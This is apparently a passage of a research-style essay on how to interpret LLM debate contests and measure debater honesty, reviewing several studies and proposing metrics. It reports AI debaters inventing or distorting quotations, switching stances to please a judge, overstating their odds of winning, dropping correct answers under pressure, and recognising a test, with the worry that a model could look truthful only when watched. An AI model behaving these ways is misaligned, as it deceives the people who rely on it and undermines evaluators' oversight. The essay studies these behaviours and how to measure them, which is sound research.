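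The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did the debating, while GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 took the comprehension test. The researchers used different models so that none would mark its own speeches, but as a result no single model was shown to debate well and understand poorly. The test also measured how well models applied a particular marking scheme. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 often ignored the requested format, and a model can misapply a label without misunderstanding the argument. Even the annotators' agreement on the winner was only 0.41.

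The objection still matters because a win rate alone can't rule it out. An experimenter can test it after the contest by asking each debater about its own transcripts: which of the opponent's objections it left unanswered, which claim its conclusion depended on, and whether the conclusion would still follow if a particular quotation were false. Human readers can prepare an answer key for a sample of debates. If A wins most of the debates but answers these questions no better than B, its lead probably comes more from writing than from comprehension.

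A debate can also hide a model's tendency to give up correct answers when challenged, which matters in ordinary use. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model answers a question and then faces several turns of persuasion, which is misleading if the answer was right and corrective if it was wrong. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions was only 27%. Without persuasion, it scored 72% on a small sample of MMLU-Pro questions in Cao and Zhao's test, so it apparently gave up many correct answers under persuasion.

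A model could win most of its debates and still abandon a correct answer when a customer insists on a wrong one. Debaters are told not to give way on their assigned side, so this weakness may never affect their win rates. Someone choosing a model to advise people should test for it separately, without assigning the model a side.

### Winning a verdict and changing a mind

The win rate is an incomplete measure even of persuasion. A judge can think one side argued better without changing their own opinion, and a person can change their opinion without acting on it.

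Verdicts and changed minds may well rank two models differently, as they did in the human debates in the study by de Wynter and Yuan. People debated either ordinary ChatGPT or a GPT-4 Turbo system that followed the dialogue rules. The annotators named the human as the winner in 30% of the ChatGPT debates and 44% of the others, so ChatGPT seemed harder to beat. But 11% of participants said they had changed their position after debating the rule-following system, compared with 3% for ChatGPT. Participants also rated the rule-following system's persuasive skill higher, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.1. These differences are unreliable, though, because one group had only 10 debates and the other 28.

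Studies that measure behaviour give stronger evidence about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Llama 3.1 405B had only matched experienced debaters in the contest that Belluzzo and colleagues ran. The two studies used different systems and measures of success, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is due to progress.

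A donation shows that someone acted, which a debate verdict can't show, but it doesn't show that the argument would have survived a reply. A debate judge reads both sides, while a person talking to a canvasser usually hears only one. A model that relies on misleading claims might therefore raise a lot of money but lose debates to an opponent that exposes them. Another model might win debates with careful rebuttals that wouldn't persuade a potential donor to give.

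To compare two developers' models this way, an experimenter would randomly assign people to talk to A or B and then record what they do. If 10% of people donate after talking to B and 12% after talking to A, detecting the difference requires about 3,800 people per model. A debate contest needs far fewer judges, which makes it an easier substitute, but nobody has established how well a ranking of frontier models by debate wins predicts their ranking by donations or lasting changes of opinion.

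### Results that would support a broader claim

The most useful addition to a debate contest is to have both models answer the same questions on their own before any debates take place. This is also one of the easiest additions to make, and it lets the experimenter sort the debates by which model knew the answer. The invented figures below are for 100 answer-key questions that A and B debated from both sides.

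| Who answered correctly alone | Questions | A's debate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 50 | 56 of 100 |
| Only A | 20 | 32 of 40 |
| Only B | 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Neither model | 20 | 24 of 40 |

A wins 60% overall. On the 70 questions that both or neither could answer, it wins 80 of 140 debates, or 57%. Most of its lead therefore remains when neither model has a knowledge advantage, which suggests that A is also better at arguing. If it had won 50% on those questions, its overall lead would more likely have come from knowing more. Confirming a 57% win rate would take about 380 debates, so the experimenter should plan for more questions than the overall result requires.

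Using several judges of different strengths helps show whether model A's lead depends on substance. If A leads by a similar margin with every competent judge, including human experts, its advantage is unlikely to come from one judge's taste. If it leads only with weak judges, it may be better at sounding right. If it leads only with experts, it could be making better arguments that other judges can't follow.

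An answer key also allows separate win rates for defending correct and incorrect answers, but these are easy to misread when only two models compete. Suppose A wins 80% of its debates when defending the correct answer and 40% when defending the incorrect one. Every debate A loses is a win for B with the opposite answer, so B wins 60% with correct answers and 20% with incorrect ones. A leads by 20 points in both cases. The two leads are always equal, so they can't show whether A is better at defending correct answers or incorrect ones.

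Having A and B each debate a third model, C, on the same questions and from both sides solves this problem. If both win 80% of debates when defending the correct answer, but A wins 50% when defending the incorrect answer and B wins only 35%, then A does better than B only when defending wrong answers. That may make A a better advocate for a difficult case, but it would be poor evidence that A is better at working out what is true.

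## What unequal win rates say about honesty

A model that defends wrong answers better than its rival may be less honest, or it may be a better advocate. The experimenter told both models what to argue, so a win with a false answer is weak evidence of what either would do when free to choose.

### Arguing an assigned answer

Lying usually means asserting something one believes to be false. Carro and colleagues point out that contests with answer-key questions don't account for what the debaters believe. A debater arguing for the wrong answer may believe that answer is right. It is then mistaken rather than lying, and it may argue as well as its opponent.

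A debater that defends an answer it knows is false isn't clearly lying, because the judge knows that the experimenter assigned the sides and that one debater must be wrong, much as a jury knows that a barrister speaks for a client. The debater deceives the judge in a more ordinary sense if it invents a quotation, misreports its opponent or denies a fact it would confirm if asked directly. But it could also win with a false answer by pointing out real gaps in the other side's case, and both kinds of victory count equally toward the win rate.

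Conceding a point also lowers a debater's win rate, even when the concession is honest. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when arguing for the incorrect answer, and called this a self-defeating bias.

Suppose A and B argue equally well, and each wins 70% of its debates when defending the correct answer and 30% when defending the incorrect one. A then starts conceding a fifth of the debates where its answer is incorrect. It still wins 30% of the rest, so its win rate with incorrect answers falls to 24%, and B's win rate with correct answers rises to 76%. B now leads by 53% to 47% overall and looks better at defending correct answers, although only A's behaviour has changed. Refusals have the same effect if the rules count them as losses.

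### Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Gemini 1.5 Pro

Concessions of this kind occurred repeatedly in *Arguing for the Truth*, a study by Denise Mester in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. All three models are now old, but the study shows how hard it is to infer honesty from the results of a contest between two models.

Mester used 50 questions. Half came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with matching Wikipedia articles that the judge didn't see. The other half came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with five questions each on philosophy, law, physics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. For each MMLU question, Mester kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. The models debated each question twice, swapping roles and answers. They wrote their openings without seeing each other's, argued for three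 rounds with a comment or question from the judge after each, and finished with closing statements.

Gemini won more often on both sets of questions. Both models won more often with the correct answer than with the incorrect one.

In several mathematics and physics debates, debaters abandoned their assigned answers. Some switched to an answer that wasn't one of the two options. Others admitted their mistake and offered to work out the right answer with their opponent. One wrote, "As a mathematician, I must uphold mathematical truth." Claude once addressed a note to the "human evaluator", saying that it understood the instruction to maintain its position but had to acknowledge an argument that was definitely wrong.

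Mester told the models to act as experts in the subject for MMLU, but called them skilled debaters in the BoolQ prompt. Mester suggests that the expert role may have encouraged accuracy. The questions may also have played a part, since a random wrong answer to an algebra problem may leave a debater with nothing to argue. Running the same algebra questions under the "skilled debater" prompt would help separate the two causes.

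Mester also worries that a model that recognises a test could appear truthful during the test and deceive people at other times. Claude's note shows that it recognised the test. That isn't evidence of deception, but it means that concessions in a debate are weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also contradicted itself in six BoolQ debates. It chose "True" as the correct answer and then named the debater arguing "False" as the winner, although its prompt required the winner to be the debater whose answer it believed. Mester counted the declared winner, which didn't affect the overall win rates because each model got three of the six wins. But it did affect the judge's measured accuracy. For example, the judge correctly answered that people born in Guam are US citizens, but was scored as wrong. It was scored as right on another question after incorrectly answering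 that *El Dorado* and *Rio Bravo* are the same film.

In a debate about contract law, the judge gave a third answer that combined parts of both sides' arguments. Mester gave the win to the debater the judge had named. An experimenter can avoid these decisions by asking the judge only for an answer and working out the winner from it.

### Why two models share one truth advantage

The truth advantage is how much more often a debater wins with the correct answer than with the incorrect one. In a contest between only two models, both always have the same truth advantage, so comparing the two figures can't show which model is more truthful.

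Let $a$ be A's win rate when A has the correct answer, and $b$ be B's win rate when B has it. Each debate has one winner, so when B has the correct answer, A wins the remaining $1-b$. If each model has the correct answer equally often, A's balanced win rate and the judge's accuracy are:

$$W_A = \frac{a+1-b}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

To find each model's truth advantage, subtract its win rate with the incorrect answer from its win rate with the correct one:

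$$T_A = a-(1-b) = a+b-1, \qquad T_B = b-(1-a) = a+b-1$$

The shared figure is twice the judge's accuracy minus one, so it describes the contest as a whole and can't distinguish between the two debaters. Counting a tie as half a win for each side doesn't change this. In the example above, A's concessions raised the truth advantage of both A and B from 40 to 46 points.

The same balanced win rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. In both of these invented contests, A wins 60% of the debates:

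| | A wins with the correct answer ($a$) | B wins with the correct answer ($b$) | A wins with the incorrect answer | Judge accuracy | Truth advantage of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest | 90% | 70% | 30% | 80% | 60 points |
| Second contest | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 0 points |

In the first contest, the judge usually finds the right answer and A is somewhat better at arguing from either side. In the second, A wins 60% of the time whether its answer is true or false, and the judge is no more accurate than chance. Anyone who relies on A's arguments would want to know which contest produced the 60%. The experimenter already has the verdicts needed to calculate $a$ and $b$, so there is no reason not to report both values.

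Another calculation seems to get around the problem, which is to ask what share of each model's wins came with the correct answer. In the first contest, this is 75% for A (90 of every 120 wins) and 87.5% for B (70 of every 80). B looks more truthful, but only because it wins less. The share equals

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{T}{4W}$$

where $T$ is the shared truth advantage and $W$ is the model's own balanced win rate. Whenever the judge does better than chance, the model that loses more debates gets the higher share.

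The figures in *Arguing for the Truth* may conflict with this identity. Mester describes the gap between correct and incorrect ratings on MMLU as large, "particularly" for Gemini, at 19.16 points, and reports a gap of only 0.34 points for Claude on BoolQ. The wording implies that the two models' gaps differed on each benchmark, which is impossible if both models' ratings are shares of the same debates.

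Likely causes of a difference are using a different denominator, such as dividing by a model's wins instead of its debates, or counting a debate for one model but not the other. Averaging the ratings over the two role assignments, as Mester did, doesn't explain a difference, because under either assignment Claude had the incorrect answer in the same debates where Gemini had the correct one.

If the gaps follow the definitions used here, the judge was right about 60% of the time on MMLU and 50% on BoolQ, which fits Mester's remark that accuracy was lower than in earlier research. Neither gap is good evidence about either model, because each set had only 50 debates. Assuming the debates are independent, the margin of error on each gap is roughly 27 points either way, and rescoring a single verdict would move the gap by about 4 points.

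### Recovering a figure for each model

To get a separate figure for each model, the experimenter needs more than the debates between the two. One method is to give each model two ratings, as Khan and colleagues did, one for defending correct answers ($E^C$) and one for defending incorrect ones ($E^I$):

$$P(A\ \text{wins with the correct answer against}\ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B^I-E_A^C)/400}}$$

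The formula treats model A with a correct answer and model A with an incorrect answer as two different players. When only two models compete, A's "correct" player meets only B's "incorrect" player, and B's "correct" player meets only A's "incorrect" one. These two pairings have no player in common, so the debates can't determine the difference between a model's two ratings.

A third model, C, completes the chain. Let $L(X,Y)$ be the log-odds that X beats Y when X has the correct answer. A's own truth advantage in log-odds is then:

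$$t_A = L(A,B)+L(C,A)-L(C,B)$$

The first term measures how well A defends the truth against B. The other two measure how much more easily C beats A than it beats B when A and B defend false answers. We use that comparison to convert A's result against B into an expected result against a copy of A.

Suppose A with the correct answer beats B 80% of the time, and B with the correct answer beats A 65% of the time. Both have a truth advantage of 45 points in their direct debates. C with the correct answer beats A 70% of the time and B 75%. The formula then gives a truth advantage in log-odds of about 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so A with the correct answer should beat a copy of itself about 76% of the time, and B should do so about 70% of the time. The debates in which C defends false answers provide a second estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would produce, the models' skills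 don't fit on a single scale.

Self-play debates measure the same thing directly, because the judge's accuracy is the model's win rate with the correct answer. With 100 self-play debates, a result of 76% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The estimate through C is much less precise, since with 100 debates behind each of its three win rates, A's 76% could be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Self-play is therefore better unless the experimenter is already running a tournament.

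A per-model figure still mixes knowledge, willingness and skill. A model may do well in self-play because the copy with the correct answer knows the subject and finds decisive evidence, or because it is good at exposing mistakes. The copy with the false answer may also argue half-heartedly or concede. Suppose the judge would be right 60% of the time if a model never conceded. If the copy with the false answer concedes in 30% of debates, accuracy rises to 72%:

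$$0.30+0.70\times0.60 = 0.72$$

Another model could reach 72% through better rebuttals, without making a single concession. A third might score 50%, however honest it is, because it knows nothing about the subject and argues both answers equally badly.

The judge's beliefs also affect the figure. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) gives the example of a judge who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 and must assess the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The claim is true but sounds like an argument against masks. A debater defending it could lose because of the judge's general opinion of masks, and its truth advantage would then fall for a reason unrelated to how it argued.

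### Whether more persuasive debaters help the judge

Persuasive debaters might make verdicts more accurate, even if win rates can't show which model is more honest. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, better debaters should make that difference clearer.

The 2024 tournament by Khan and colleagues supports this. All the debaters were more persuasive when arguing for correct answers. In self-play debates on a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The pattern held for other judges, and stronger judges were more accurate regardless of the debaters' skill.

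Khan and colleagues found the opposite in consultancy, where the model has no opponent, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. They suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so extra optimisation improves the arguments for wrong answers more. With the strongest models, people were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Most chatbot use is closer to consultancy, because nobody argues against the model. A model that helps judges find the truth when it debates an equal may mislead them more when it argues alone.

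Khan and colleagues also read the debates in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the correct answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. A debater with a false answer therefore often wins because its opponent argued badly, and may not have deceived the judge.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, again with separate ratings for true and false answers. Later summaries of their results conflict. *Arguing for the Truth* cites the paper as finding that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* says that judge accuracy didn't rise with persuasiveness, and reports the same for its own seven debaters on maths questions. The summaries could both be accurate if "stronger" refers to the debaters' general capability and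 "persuasiveness" to their ratings. According to the second paper, the rating analysis had only five debaters, too few to show a slight trend in either direction.

In more recent studies, whether debate helps depends on the judge. Elasky and Nakasako used GPT-5 and Qwen models on coding problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Debate didn't meaningfully improve accuracy over consultancy, and judges did just as well when the researchers removed all the speeches. In such a contest, the truth advantage reflects the judge's own ability to check a solution rather than anything about the debaters. Debate did help judges above the capability floor that Elasky and colleagues described, so published contest results should include how much the debates add to the judge's accuracy.

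The encouraging result from Khan and colleagues also came from evenly matched debaters, but two developers' models may differ in skill. In the next table, which uses invented figures, only the skill gap changes. Having the correct answer always adds 1.39 to a debater's log-odds of winning, enough for 80% accuracy between equals.

| A's lead in skill (log-odds) | A's balanced win rate | A wins with the incorrect answer | Judge accuracy |
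|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 66% | 40% | 76% |
| 2 | 81% | 65% | 66% |

When A is much stronger, it wins most debates even when it is wrong, which is why Irving and colleagues preferred equal debaters. Low judge accuracy in a lopsided contest doesn't mean that either model has become less honest.

### Arguing for and against a model's own view

Carro and colleagues came closer to the usual meaning of lying by measuring what the debaters believed. Before the debates, they asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent stance as its belief. They acknowledge that this measure is fairly weak. A model that gives the same answer every time may only be repeating a habit from training.

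They then gave each model one rating for arguing for the stance it had endorsed and another for arguing against it, using Khan and colleagues' formula for correct and incorrect answers. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own stance. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were almost equally persuasive when arguing for their own stances. Claude fell further behind o3 when arguing against its own stance, which accounts for most of o3's lead.

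o3 may have won for reasons other than being better at insincerity. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, a model's own stance was the easier side to argue, as it probably was on whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. Claude may also have been less thorough in following the instruction to argue the other side, which some users would count in its favour.

GPT-5-chat rated arguments against a model's own stance higher than arguments for it, and the differences were far larger than chance would produce. One possible explanation, which Carro and colleagues raise but doubt applies to language models, is that lying takes effort for people and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, which could read as higher quality. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular stance needs more explanation. A model has little to add to "don't lie about your certificates",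 but has to find reasons and examples to defend the opposite. Either way, a well-supported argument doesn't show that the model agrees with it.

Carro and colleagues found that when models could choose a stance to suit the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their own view more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more often with one. Abandoning a view to suit the judge is a kind of dishonesty that a contest with assigned sides can't reveal, because the experimenter chooses which side each model argues.

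An experimenter could separate the effect of a model's belief from that of the judge's by using questions on which A and B hold opposite views. In one debate of each side-swapped pair, both models argue for their own views, and in the other both argue against them. The judge should favour A's view on half the questions and B's on the rest. Suppose A wins 50% of the debates when both models are sincere and 62% when neither is. A is then relatively better at arguing for what it doesn't believe, though B's reluctance to argue against its own view could produce the same result.

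### When both debaters expect to win

Asking a debater may be the easiest way to find out whether it believes in its case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100.

If both debaters judged their chances accurately, the two bets in a debate would add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3 after the closing ones, so opponents' final bets averaged about 167 combined. In 61.7% of the debates, both models put their chance of winning at 75% or more.

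The models were overconfident even against copies of themselves. When told that their opponent was equally capable, they put their chance of winning at 64.1% on average at the start of the debate and 75.2% at the end. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%. College debaters in an earlier study were about as overconfident at the start, giving themselves a 65% chance on average.

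A model can be overconfident without being dishonest, because it can sincerely misjudge how well it is doing. Comparing its bet with the private reasoning it wrote alongside the bet is a closer test of honesty. Prasad and Nguyen found a mismatch in 17.6% of the self-play cases where that reasoning contained a number, and in 20.4% when the opponent could see the bets. The small increase could mean the models bluffed slightly more in public, but the evidence is weak because only 40% to 50% of the private reasoning included a number.

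These results show that a debater's own account of its case is a poor measure of honesty. A model that reports 85% confidence in a false answer may be lying, or it may have come to overestimate its chances while arguing. The reminder about even odds also shows how easily the prompt changes the reported confidence. It is safer to ask each model the original question in a new conversation, where it has no side to defend.

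### Measuring honesty directly

A better approach is to count specific honest and dishonest acts in the transcripts, separately from who won. Three such acts are practical to measure in most contests.

| Measure | What to count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Quotations, figures and sources that don't exist | Formatting errors can look like inventions |
| Misquotation | Real quotations that a debater altered or used misleadingly | Deciding what is misleading takes a human reader |
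| Concession when refuted | Replies that admit a decisive objection is right | Some models give way to bad objections too |

**Invented evidence** is easiest to count when the debaters share a text that the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues had a program compare each quotation with the story and count it as fake if it was more than seven words long and matched no sequence of words in the story. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and weaker ones used more fakes. GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer than the Claude models and GPT-3.5 did. Winning was therefore associated with honesty in that contest, but the judge was told to trust only quotations that the program had verified. Where no program checks quotations, inventing evidence may help a debater win. When the researchers removed the quotation system, judges became less accurate, because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie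 more easily.

Experimenters should report the rate of invented quotations per quotation as well as per debate, since some models quote more than others. Claude models, for example, used more but shorter quotations than the rest. Comparing models also takes a large sample when inventions are rare. If model A invents 4% of its quotations and model B invents 2%, the experimenter needs about 1,140 quotations from each to detect the difference, and more if the inventions cluster in a few debates.

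Letting the judge check only some of the facts can make its verdicts worse. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, debaters argued about fictional continents that only they could read about. When the judge could check a limited number of facts through yes-or-no questions, it did worse on average than with no checks. One possible reason is that a judge that finds one claim true then trusts all of that debater's other claims. The experimenter should check every quotation after the debate, without letting the results affect the verdict.

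The experimenter can then measure how much the invented quotations helped by having a fresh copy of the judge read the same transcripts with those quotations marked as false. If A's win rate falls from 60% to 53%, the invented quotations probably account for about 7 points. Some of the drop may come from the judge punishing A for cheating, so the experimenter should also test a third version that deletes the invented quotations without comment.

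**Misquotation** is harder to detect because the words may be genuine. A debater can leave out "not", cut the part of a sentence that hurts its case, or present a character's lie as the narrator's statement. A program can flag quotations that nearly match the text, but only a reader who sees the surrounding passage can judge whether the change matters. Two readers should mark each quotation without knowing which model used it or which answer is correct. They can mark misstatements of the opponent's arguments in the same way, so this measure also works for motions without a source text.

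To judge whether other kinds of false statements are dishonest, the experimenter needs to check what the model believes. If a debater says a treaty dates from 1848, the experimenter can ask the same model for the date several times in new conversations. If it consistently answers 1846, it contradicted its own belief in the debate, which is much closer to lying than an honest mistake is. This check also keeps the less knowledgeable model from looking more dishonest than it is.

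Testing **concession when refuted** requires a conclusive refutation. Early in a debate, the experimenter inserts an opposing speech that proves one of the model's claims wrong, then reads the model's next reply. The model may admit the mistake, silently drop the claim or repeat it. Both models should face equally strong refutations, and the prompt has to allow concessions. Carro and colleagues' prompt forbids them, so a model that keeps arguing under it is only following instructions.

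The same test needs an equal number of false refutations, because a model that concedes to everything isn't being honest. Suppose A concedes after 60% of the valid refutations and 10% of the false ones, while B concedes after 70% and 50%. B concedes more often, but A is much better at conceding only when it should, because its two rates differ by 50 points and B's differ by 20. A model could still recognise that a refutation is valid and not concede, so the experimenter should also ask it in a new conversation whether each refutation is correct. If A recognises 90% of the valid ones there but concedes after only 60% in the debate, it fails to concede in about a third of the cases where it can recognise that the refutation is valid.
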